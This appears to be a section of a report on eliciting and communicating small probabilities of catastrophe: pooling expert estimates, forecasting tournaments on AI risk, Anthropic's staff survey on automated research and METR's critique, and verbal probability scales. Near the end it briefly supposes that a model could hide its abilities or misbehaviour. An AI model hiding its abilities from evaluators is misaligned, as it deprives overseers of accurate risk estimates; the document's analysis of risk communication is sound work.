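Suppose five experts' second estimates of the probability of a catastrophe are 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is 2.2% and the median is 0.1%.

Another rule uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't: o = p/(1 − p). The geometric mean of odds multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability with p = o/(1 + o). Here it gives about 0.1%, like the median. Depending on the rule, the same five estimates therefore give figures that differ by a factor of 22. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the arithmetic mean implies 22,000 expected deaths and the median 1,000.

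The table shows how each rule responds when one expert leaves or changes an answer.

| Pooling rule | All five | The 1-in-10 expert leaves | The highest answer becomes 1 in 2 | The lowest becomes 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.2% | 0.28% | 10.2% | 2.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.055% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.1% | 0.032% | 0.16% | 0.016% |

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the five experts understands the situation, the others don't, and nobody can tell which is which. Each expert then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the rules of probability require averaging their probabilities. Ord and colleagues' formula for a flawed argument works the same way. Assuming that only one expert is right is natural when estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, because at least some of them must be badly wrong. The drawback of the mean is that 90%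 of the pooled figure comes from one person, who may have misread the question.

The geometric mean of odds suits cases where all five experts are estimating the same thing and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because their errors then tend to cancel. It has a good record on ordinary forecasting questions, where events happen fairly often. For rare catastrophes, it is too sensitive to very low estimates. If one expert's estimate changes from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, their practical opinion has hardly changed, but the pooled figure falls by more than 80%. A single estimate of zero also makes the pooled figure zero, whatever the other experts answer.

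The median protects against careless answers at both extremes and against people who exaggerate to move the result. It fairly summarizes what a typical expert thinks. But if the two most worried experts became certain of disaster, the median would still be 0.1%, which makes it hard to defend as a basis for deciding whether to release a model.

For a release decision, the arithmetic mean is the best starting point, once the organisers have checked that the expert who gave the highest estimate was answering the right question. High estimates strongly affect the mean, which is appropriate here because ignoring a well-informed expert who estimates a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is a worse mistake than taking a confused expert too seriously for a few weeks.

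Whatever pooling rule it uses, the developer should publish all five estimates. A panel in which everyone says 2.2% has the same mean as this one, but it calls for different action because its members have little to learn from one another. In the divided panel, finding out why one person says one in ten could cut the mean to an eighth of its value or raise it several times over, so the next month's work should go there. Publishing the estimates also lets readers who distrust the pooling rule apply their own. Newspapers might report only the "one in ten", but at present they have to guess what "low" means.

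### What panels on AI have found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is still one of the most thorough attempts to elicit probabilities of this kind. According to Karger's *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), it had 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters and half subject experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they worked on 59 questions, first alone and then in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate, after which everyone forecast again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would soon have answers, and on more distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

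*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report median probabilities of extinction caused by AI of about 3% among domain experts and 0.4% among superforecasters. The two groups discussed the question for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views. A later project asked people on both sides which questions, if answered by 2030, would most change their minds. The best questions would close only about one point of a 20-point gap. Exchanging reasons helps when people have misunderstood each other, but these groups had different general expectations about how quickly the world changes,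 which no single argument or result was going to settle.

If a developer asked only experts or only superforecasters, that choice would largely determine the estimate it got. Experts can argue that superforecasters earned their records on questions about the next year or so, where success depends mostly on knowing how often such events usually happen. But the experts may themselves be a skewed group, since people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Both objections have some merit, which is a good reason to ask both groups and report their estimates separately.

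For a study of AI and biological risk published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%. If AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the same specialists put it at 1.5%. With tighter safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, their estimate fell to about 0.4%.

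These are ordinary-sized probabilities, and the questions are conditional, which proved valuable. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests showed that a model had already done so by the time the study appeared. Their forecast of AI progress was therefore out of date, but their estimate of how such a model would change the risk was still usable. A developer could use the same design by asking experts to estimate the risk at several test scores, then reporting the estimate for the score its model achieved. The early arrival is also a reason for caution about the panel's estimates, since it amounts to a test question that most of the panel got wrong.

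The largest recent panel took part in a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of one another's answers and the reasons for them. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming organisations added no new safeguards, the panel estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years, and a 21% chance for weapons and cyberattacks. These were the highest estimates among the 18 risks that reached 10%. Assuming practical safeguards, both estimates fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

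Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their 24 figures, because they did not ask for a joint probability and the risks probably overlap. For example, somebody who misuses a model to build a weapon appears under more than one heading. If the risks were independent, with 18 at exactly 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 89%.

The panel's figures are also arithmetic means, and the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. If 45 of 50 experts put that probability at zero for some risk and the other five put it at 50%, the mean would be 5% and the median zero. The published numbers are best read as evidence that at least a substantial minority of the experts is very worried. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasts from tournaments with a stricter definition of catastrophe ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

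Selection may also explain part of the difference. Only 20% of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers tracked completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form, and people rated only the risks they knew about. Those who study a danger are likely to worry about it more than average. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that generalists couldn't tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a good reason to have specialists rank the risks, which was the researchers' main aim, but a weaker reason to take the percentages literally.

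### Estimates near zero

Small probabilities are hard to elicit because errors mostly push estimates up. Suppose 1,000 people believe that an event has a one-in-a-million chance, but ten of them misread the question and answer 50%. The mean becomes 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the majority's estimate. Underestimates cannot offset this, since nobody can answer less than zero.

The answer format can matter just as much. In a follow-up to the tournament, the organisers asked members of the public about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. People who typed a percentage gave a median of about 2%. Others from the same population saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "one in so many". Their median was about one in 30 million, nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, discussed the experiment in the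 80,000 Hours interview.

The lower answer is not necessarily the true one, because both question formats anchor respondents. A box that asks for a percentage makes 1% look like the smallest sensible answer, and a list of lightning strikes and similar accidents makes tiny numbers look normal. The experiment shows that many people have no settled belief at this scale, so their answers depend a good deal on how the question is asked. Specialists who work with small probabilities every day may give steadier answers, but an organiser should test that on the panel.

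Organisers can reduce the problem by asking for the same probability in both formats and having each expert explain any difference. They can also ask for the risk over one year and over ten years. The ten-year figure should be about ten times the one-year figure if the yearly risk is small and constant. The best option is to ask about steps whose probabilities lie between 1% and 99%, a range people have some practice estimating, and multiply the answers, allowing for any dependence between steps.

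### The survey of 16 Anthropic staff

Anthropic's February rating of "very low" for automated research rested largely on a survey of its own employees, because its automated tests were no longer much help. On one internal set of research tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. A score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore asked 16 technical employees whether the model, with better tools built around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none thought so.

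METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the staff arrived at that result. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was one in a million. Five of the 16 initially chose something higher. Anthropic's staff then contacted those five and reported that the respondents had either been thinking of an easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR objected in its original review that the report had counted this person as a "no", and expected Anthropic to correct it.

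Following up is sensible, and the IDEA protocol devotes a stage to it, but Anthropic's staff followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, by imagining a harder threshold. The follow-ups also took place over direct messages. A second private estimate would have let people keep their first answer without having to defend it. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure.

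The survey's wording leaned the same way. It opened by telling people that their answers would be one of the company's main inputs for ruling the capability threshold in or out, and the key question sat in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording a minor issue. It was more doubtful that people can judge how much AI changes their work at all, and it had evidence from a trial it ran in 2025. Experienced software developers in that trial believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. Because those developers overestimated how much AI helped, the trial doesn't show that Anthropic's staff underestimated it, only that their impressions could be well off.

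Even if the 16 negative answers were honest and well informed, the sample would be small. By the exact version of the rule of three, those answers are compatible with as many as 17% of all technical staff believing the opposite. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage. It also wanted to know how long each person had used the model.

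Anthropic has a reasonable defence. The staff used the model every day, and Anthropic had deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure as well as enthusiasts. The question also had a safety margin, since a model that cannot replace a junior researcher is a long way from automating all of a company's research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically without replacing everyone, by carrying out every experiment while people still chose the direction. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

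In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. This time nobody followed up, and the system card reports the raw counts, which is an improvement. The staff suspected the numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had in February, but had no evidence about how similar questioning would change the other answers. The Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, a qualitative judgement based on talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic concedes in the card that the basis for this judgement is hard to make clear to others.

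Everyone in these surveys worked for the company whose product they were judging, and a high answer could have brought new restrictions on their own work. That doesn't make them dishonest, and employees have sometimes raised alarms that outsiders could not. Outsiders have interests too, since some have built careers on warning about AI and others depend on developers for access. Anthropic could address most of these conflicts by putting the same question to ten employees and ten outsiders under confidentiality agreements, having someone outside the company collect the answers, and publishing both sets side by side. If the insiders' median were one in 10,000 and the outsiders' one in 100, the board would learn more from the gap than from either figure.

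## Choosing words, numbers or both

Pooling a panel's estimates gives a developer a figure, such as one in 1,000. The developer can publish the figure, a phrase, or both in its risk report. Anthropic's staff published phrases, partly because they had not agreed on a number. American intelligence officials also used a phrase instead of a number in 1951, and one of them later asked the others what they had meant by it.

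### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the Board of National Estimates, which wrote forecasts for the US government, concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board, what odds that meant. Kent said his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

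Kent then asked the rest of the board the same question. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that each member had somewhat different odds in mind, ranging from 20% to 80%. They had worked on the text together and approved it without noticing that they disagreed. It was their 29th estimate, and Kent wondered whether they had really agreed on any of the others.

The board's views differed by a factor of four, but people who agree to call the risk of a catastrophe "very low" could differ by a factor of a thousand in the probability they mean.

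Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that gave each phrase a numerical value. The lowest phrase, "almost certainly not", meant 7%, give or take 5 points, so the chart had no phrase for probabilities between 2% and impossibility. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought a writer could convey only a general impression. Kent conceded that many readers would ignore exact definitions, and gave up trying to get the chart printed in every estimate. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, also written for the CIA, describes a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement about other expressions.

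### What readers take the words to mean

Many organisations now use a verbal-numerical scale, as Kent wanted. This is a published list that ties each verbal probability term (a word or phrase standing for a probability, such as "unlikely") to a numerical band. The best-studied scale is that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. On that scale, "very unlikely" means a probability below 10%.

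Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understood the terms as the IPCC defines them. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the writers had in mind. Some volunteers got no guidance, some could open the scale by clicking a button, and the rest saw the numbers beside each term. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% without numbers in the sentence and 17% with them, which is still above the IPCC's ceiling.

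The button made little difference. Of the volunteers who had it, 7.5% gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely within the IPCC's band, compared with 4.6% of those without guidance. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences contained a second negative, which may have confused some people, so 33% is probably too high as a general estimate. But half of these readers were out by at least a factor of three, and mild confusion would not explain an error that large.

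The same researchers, with Michael Smithson, repeated the experiment around the world in 2014, collecting almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in every sample took the statements to be closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. Putting numbers beside the terms made readers' interpretations more accurate and more alike across languages. This consistency matters for translated documents, because *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers departed further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers did.

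Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the scale that US intelligence agencies use, on which "very unlikely" means 5–20%. Their 924 participants, about half of them Australian, read eight sentences from intelligence reports. One group saw only the words, a second could click a link to the scale, a third could hover over the term to see the numbers, and a fourth saw the numbers in brackets in the sentence. Only the brackets made a large difference. Fewer than half of those with the link clicked on it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight sentences.

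No participant in these experiments saw numbers without words. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, added that condition, using the NATO scale. They told 1,202 people in Canada and the United States about 1,000 displaced civilians in an invented crisis, and gave them an analyst's forecast, in words, numbers or both, about whether half would survive. With words alone, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same, both close to 50%. Many people seem to have answered 50% because they could not turn the word into a number. About 37% of those who saw only words answered within a percentage point of 50%, compared with 6% of those who saw only numbers.

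The table shows how often people's best estimates fell inside the official band. The rows are not directly comparable because the scales have bands of different widths.

| Experiment | Scale | Words only | Words and numbers | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, 2009 | IPCC | 47% | 59% | Not tested |
| The 2014 study that Budescu describes | IPCC | 27% | 40% | Not tested |
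| Wintle and colleagues | US intelligence | 59% | 82% | Not tested |
| Mandel and Irwin | NATO | 40% | 69% | 69% |

Numbers in the sentence helped every time, and in the one experiment that could test it, the words added nothing to them.

These experiments all concern fairly ordinary probabilities. The lowest band in any of them was the IPCC's "below 10%", so they are only indirect evidence about one in 10,000. An online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski comes a little closer. Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, asked more than 5,000 people for a percentage to match each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated the answers. The table shows the three phrases with the lowest medians, with "unlikely" for comparison:

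| Phrase | Median answer | Range of the middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1% to 10% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1% to 20% |
| Remote chance | 5% | 1% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5% to 30% |

Most people who took the quiz were British or American native English speakers, so they probably found it easier than the general public would. Their answers may still be too high, because people tend to avoid tiny numbers when asked for a percentage, as the follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed. But if the results are even roughly right, English has no everyday phrase that most people take to mean one in 10,000. A writer who uses "highly unlikely" to mean that may leave a typical reader with a figure 500 times too high.

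### Severe outcomes, extreme outcomes and negative wording

A probability word's meaning also depends on what it describes. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people to put numbers on such words in medical scenarios. People gave the same word a higher number when they thought the condition was common, and also when it was serious. These influences are hard to separate because serious conditions tend to be rarer. Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, therefore varied an outcome's severity without changing how common it was. People still took the same word to mean a higher probability when the outcome was severe. A plausible reason is that underestimating a serious danger usually does more harm than overestimating it.

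A catastrophe's severity should lead readers to attach a higher number to a probability phrase, while the belief that catastrophes hardly ever happen should lead them to attach a lower one. Nobody can say in advance which influence will be stronger for a particular reader, so a developer can't correct for them by choosing a milder or stronger word. These influences also make ratings of different events hard to compare. Anthropic rated the risk of "catastrophic outcomes" as "very low" in February 2026 and gave the same rating to the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" in April. A reader could reasonably have attached a higher number to "very low" in February because the outcome sounded worse.

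The choice of words also affects which outcomes people imagine. Karl Halvor Teigen, Marie Juanchich and Anine Riege (2013) asked people what an "improbable" outcome would be in a set of results, such as exam grades. Most often they chose a result that nobody had got, rather than one that few people had got. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) found the same with sea levels in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. They showed people a graph of how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise and asked them to complete a sentence about an "unlikely" rise. About 60% chose a value that no model had projected, compared with 11% when the sentence was about a rise that had "a small possibility" of happening. Most participants understood the graph, and they were just as likely as the others to choose a value that no model had projected.

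Someone who reads that an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely" may assume it won't happen, even if the writer meant a one-in-a-thousand chance. Adding a number may not help if it comes after the words. Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark (2018) compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely (20% chance)" and "20% chance (unlikely)". According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people who saw "unlikely" first still tended to choose outcomes at or beyond the end of the range. When the number came first, their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one.

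Juanchich and colleagues also studied negative wording. "Unlikely" and "a small probability" can stand for the same number, but "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening. In one of their experiments, people completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…" by choosing a reason for a flood (the area is close to the river) or against one (it is far from the river).

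| Wording | Average probability people gave | Chose a reason against the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 19% | 91% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% |

The wording also affects how much scientific support people think a forecast has. In another of the experiments, 802 people in the UK each read one of four versions of an IPCC projection and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it. The average estimate was 42 when the text said warming was "unlikely" to reach 3°C, 59 when it gave "a small probability" of reaching 3°C, and 62 when it gave a probability of 10–33%. Readers of a newspaper headline also thought the evidence was weaker when a forecast of warming used "unlikely".

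The effect was smaller when the projected warming was already higher than people expected, and in the experiment with four versions the wording made no difference to how worried people were. If the result carries over to AI, people who already expect a catastrophe would be the quickest to conclude that a developer's "very unlikely" rests on thin evidence and that other experts dispute it.

### Reading "very low but not negligible"

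None of these researchers tested Anthropic's phrase, but they did test one similar to its first half, "very low". People took "the likelihood is low" as a reason to think about the event not happening, even though, like "very low", it contains no "un-" or "not". On average, they interpreted it as an 18% chance. Readers would presumably give "very low" a smaller number, though perhaps not nearly as small as the one Anthropic's staff had in mind.

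"Very low but not negligible" is better than "very low" alone because its second half reminds the reader that the event could happen. That half may even be the more useful one, since it counters the tendency to treat an unlikely catastrophe as impossible. But it is also easier to drop, as Anthropic's staff did in the sentence below their February table of ratings.

Whether a probability is "negligible" depends on what is at stake. Most people would neglect a one-in-a-million chance of missing a train, but few would neglect the same chance of an event that kills a billion people, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. Calling a probability "not negligible" is therefore closer to judging that someone should keep paying attention to the risk than to estimating its size.

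Readers may take a phrase such as "very low but not negligible" as a recommendation. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probabilities, and that numbers did the opposite. As a recommendation, the phrase is quite clear, meaning roughly "go ahead, and keep watching". That might satisfy a board deciding whether to release a model, but an outside reader who wants to check whether going ahead was justified needs the figure behind the recommendation, which the phrase leaves out.

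Writers can avoid most of these problems by beginning with the number and using positive wording, as in "There is a chance of about one in 10,000 that…". If they cannot defend a single figure, they can give two.

### Where existing scales stop

A developer could instead keep the phrase and define it on a scale, as other fields do. Most of those scales were made for questions such as whether a ceasefire will hold or a region will get drier, and they have many terms for the middle of the probability range but few for the bottom. The table shows the term each scale gives to probabilities of 0.9% and one in a million.

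| Scale | Lowest band | Term for 0.9% | Term for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Below 1% | Exceptionally unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely |
| NATO intelligence | Below 10% | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| UK intelligence | 0–5% | Remote chance | Remote chance |
| European Food Safety Authority | 0–1% | Almost impossible | Almost impossible |
| US intelligence | 1–5% | None | None |
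| UK National Risk Register | Below 0.2% | Level 2 of 5 | Level 1 of 5 |
| EU medicine leaflets | Below 0.01% | Uncommon | Very rare |
| Aircraft certification | One in a billion or less per flight hour | Probable | Remote |

The first four scales use the same term for both probabilities, although one is 9,000 times the other. The US intelligence scale begins at 1%, so it has no term for either. The National Risk Register, in which the British government ranks dangers such as pandemics and attacks on infrastructure, separates them. But its lowest level covers everything below 0.2%, including both one in 1,000 and one in a million. Its 2023 edition also assesses deliberate attacks over two years and accidents over five, so the same level can mean different yearly risks.

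Medicine leaflets define words for lower probabilities because drug companies can count how many patients have side effects. Under the EU's rules, "rare" means that a side effect occurs in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 people who take the drug. Patients take the word to mean something much more likely. The systematic review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pooled studies in which people put a number on "rare", and the average was 10%, which is between 100 and 1,000 times what the leaflet means. The review was not limited to studies of leaflet readers, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.

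Adding numbers does not entirely solve the problem, because the word still raises readers' estimates of the risk. Peter Knapp and colleagues (2016) told people about the side effects of a cancer drug, using either a number such as "up to 1 in 10" or the number and the word "common". Mandel and Irwin report that people overestimated the risk in both cases, but by much more when they also saw the word.

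Aircraft certification has the only scale in the table built for very small probabilities of disaster. Regulators require that any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable", which they define as about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The definition works because the readers are engineers who know it and have to back it up with an analysis. Someone outside the industry who heard that a crash was "remote" would have no reason to think it meant between one in ten million and one in 100,000 per hour. The scale is therefore a good precedent for communication among a developer's own staff but a poor one for the first page of a public report.

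The same words also mean different things on different scales. "Highly unlikely" means below 10% for NATO and 10–20% for British intelligence, so the two ranges share at most the 10% endpoint. "Very unlikely" means below 10% for the IPCC, 5–10% for the European Food Safety Authority and 5–20% for US intelligence. Readers who know one of these definitions may be more confident in their interpretation than other readers without being more accurate.

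### The case for words and the case for numbers

The most common argument for words is that a number would be falsely precise. That is an objection to a single number but not to a range, and the same is true of Anthropic's reason for giving no figure in October 2025. "Between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000" shows how little the staff know and still rules out one in ten. Budescu and colleagues add that words can be misleadingly vague. A quarter of the readers they studied took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, and the researchers doubted that any of the IPCC's scientists had meant that.

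Words also make agreement easier, because a committee that cannot settle on a number can usually settle on a phrase and publish its report. But the phrase may hide the disagreement readers most need to know about, as it did when Kent's board agreed in good faith on "serious possibility." Publishing each expert's estimate, as the last section recommended, is just as quick and needs no agreement.

Readers who find numbers difficult don't find scales of words any easier. Mandel and Irwin tested their participants' skill with numbers, and the less skilled they were, the less closely their readings matched the NATO scale. Earlier research that they cite found that people generally prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers, so writers who choose words to help their readers may be following their own preference.

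Some people prefer words for a more respectable reason: they fear that readers will mistake any figure for a measurement. Alan Barnes, the director of a Canadian intelligence unit, asked his analysts to put a figure out of ten beside their verbal judgements. According to Wintle and colleagues, the staff resisted numbers at first, especially percentages, because they thought readers would assume someone had calculated them scientifically. Over eight years they got used to the practice, and Barnes reported that people paid more attention to the judgements and could see the uncertainty more easily. Developers could reduce the fear further by saying plainly that the figure is a judgement.

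Readers need numbers to multiply probabilities or weigh them against benefits. The two readers of Anthropic's August formula found that they could not multiply "very low" by "somewhat low". People also pass on uncertainty more accurately when it is in numbers, as Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) found in experiments with statements from official documents. This matters because most people learn of a system card from a news report or a colleague.

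Numbers also leave less room for spin. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports experiments in which people described probabilities to others, and academic researchers described the size of economic effects to government policymakers. Some senders had a reason to be accurate, and others had a reason to push the reader's belief up or down. Senders used language strategically when they wanted to persuade. A developer who writes "very low" may not be trying to persuade anyone, but developers have an interest in seeming safe, and a reader who knows that will trust a phrase less than a figure that could embarrass the company later.

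The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that intuitive numerical probabilities tend to be overconfident and can break the rules of probability. This is a reason to use the procedures for training and testing experts, but not a reason to prefer words. An overconfident expert who writes "very low" is still overconfident, and the word makes the overconfidence harder to detect.

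A developer also has a self-interested reason to avoid numbers, which is to protect its reputation. Collins and Mandel found that when forecasters had called an event improbable, a numerical forecast hurt their credibility less than a verbal one if the event happened, but the verbal forecast was better for their credibility if it didn't. Catastrophes almost never happen in any given year, so a developer that cares about how it looks next year will do better with words unless one happens.

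On this evidence, numbers should come first, and the remaining choice is whether to add a word. A word helps readers who are skimming and gives people a term to use in meetings. It can also raise the reader's estimate, as "common" did for the cancer drug. In ordinary ranges, words and numbers together worked as well as numbers alone, so adding a word seems harmless there. Every familiar word is far too strong for one in 10,000, so leaving the word out is safer unless tests on readers show otherwise.

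### Should AI safety adopt standard terms?

Some people in AI safety have proposed that the field agree on a list of probability terms, with the IPCC's as the default. The IPCC has used defined terms for decades in a field with fierce public controversy, and a shared list is more useful than a private one. Supporters recognize that AI researchers sometimes need to discuss much smaller risks than the IPCC does, and that numbers may be better for those.

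The proposed shared list would help most with the middle of the range. Anthropic's August report called some claims "unlikely" and others "somewhat unlikely". With a shared list, readers would have known that "unlikely" meant, say, less than 33%, and staff would have had to decide whether "somewhat unlikely" meant something different. The list would have helped less with "very unlikely". Two careful readers took that rating for pervasive misalignment to mean 0.1% and 5%, and both figures fall within the IPCC's band of anything below 10%, although they differ by a factor of 50.

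The IPCC's terms could make the headline ratings less informative. If Anthropic's "very low" meant one in 20,000 and its "low" meant one in 200, both would be "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, and the rating would not have changed in August despite a hundredfold increase in the risk. With the existing words, readers could at least see that the risk had risen.

Redefining the terms to match ordinary usage, as Budescu recommends to the IPCC, would not solve this either. Budescu's team found that bands based on ordinary usage produced about 40% agreement, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. But people take the lowest terms to mean several per cent, so a scale based on ordinary usage would have no words for the smaller probabilities that matter here. Wintle and colleagues noticed the same problem and suggested that people who deal with very rare events may have to reserve some words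 for the extremes.

A scale for catastrophes therefore has to print the numbers every time and use words only as labels, without relying on their ordinary meanings. The draft below uses "probability" instead of "risk", since "risk" can also mean expected harm, and it uses the positive form that Juanchich and colleagues recommend. Its terms share one stem with different modifiers, which makes their order obvious. The last column gives the expected deaths from an event that would kill a million people, to discourage readers from treating the lower terms as reassurance.

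| Label | Probability over the stated period | Expected deaths if the event kills a million |
|---|---|---|
| High probability | 1 in 10 or more | 100,000 or more |
| Moderate probability | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Small probability | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Very small probability | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Extremely small probability | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 100 |
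| No label, only the number and the argument for it | Below 1 in a million | Less than 1 |

A figure exactly on the boundary between two bands takes the higher label. The fifth band is wider than the others because few developers will have the evidence to distinguish a chance of one in 20,000 from one in 200,000. For any estimate in that band, the writer should also give the chance that the whole argument behind it is wrong. That chance will often be the larger number and move the estimate up a band or two.

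In a report, the number would come before the label: "We estimate a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 (very small) that, between 1 September 2026 and 31 August 2027…". If an editor wants to cut one of them, it should be the label.

The scale has several weaknesses, and nobody has tested it. People who see "extremely small probability" without its number will probably think of something like 2%, since that is how people interpreted "almost no chance". Without the numbers, the scale becomes the kind of rating it was meant to replace.

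Boundaries between labels also give developers a way to make a risk sound smaller. One in 990 is "small" and one in 1,010 is "very small", so a developer whose estimate is near the line has a reason to find one more argument for the lower side. Giving the number with the label limits the damage, because readers can see that the two risks are almost the same, but a headline writer may look only at the label. A developer could also choose whichever period sounds better, since a steady risk of one in 5,000 a year is "very small" over one year and "small" over ten.

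The labels might also do harm by sounding reassuring. "Very small" may accurately describe a one-in-2,000 chance of a million deaths and still leave readers thinking that somebody has decided the chance is acceptable. Readers can likewise take "very low but not negligible" as a recommendation when it only states a probability, and changing the adjective does not prevent this.

Mandel and Irwin raise a further objection to every scale of this sort. A reader who sees "1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 (very small)" can't tell whether the two numbers define the label or show how uncertain the experts are. The five experts in the last section gave estimates from one in 100,000 to one in 10, which span "extremely small" to "high". Their median of one in 1,000 would get the single label "small", with a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Readers would take that band for the experts' uncertainty, even though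 four of the five estimates would be outside it or on its edge. In a case like this, the writer should drop the label and print the experts' own range.

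## Stating ranges and confidence

If a developer gives its expert panel's range as "1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000", readers also need to know how likely the range is to contain the true probability. For a 90% range, there should be a 5% chance that the true probability is below 1 in 100,000 and a 5% chance that it is above 1 in 1,000. If the developer leaves out the 90%, some readers will take the two ends as hard limits, and others will take them as the panel's lowest and highest estimates.

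"The true probability" also needs explaining when the event can happen only once. The probability of a global catastrophe next year is a degree of belief, not a rate that enough test runs would reveal, so the staff's range for it is a forecast of their own opinion. They think there is a 90% chance that their estimate would fall between the two figures if they could settle the open questions, such as whether the model can hide its abilities. A wide range means they have a lot left to find out.

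### Why the ranges are so wide

When tests produce no failures, the rule of three gives only an upper bound on the probability of failure, so the lower end of the range is almost unconstrained.

Multiplying several uncertain factors widens a range further. Suppose staff calculate a probability of 1 in 10,000 from four factors, each known to within a factor of three either way. If the four errors are independent, they tend to partly cancel, and the exponent on the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of factors. The product is then uncertain by 3^√4, or a factor of nine either way, so the range runs from 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 1,100. If the errors all go the same way, perhaps because every factor depends on the belief that models cannot hide misbehaviour, the uncertainty is 3⁴, or a factor of 81, and the range runs from 1 in 810,000 to about 1 in 120.

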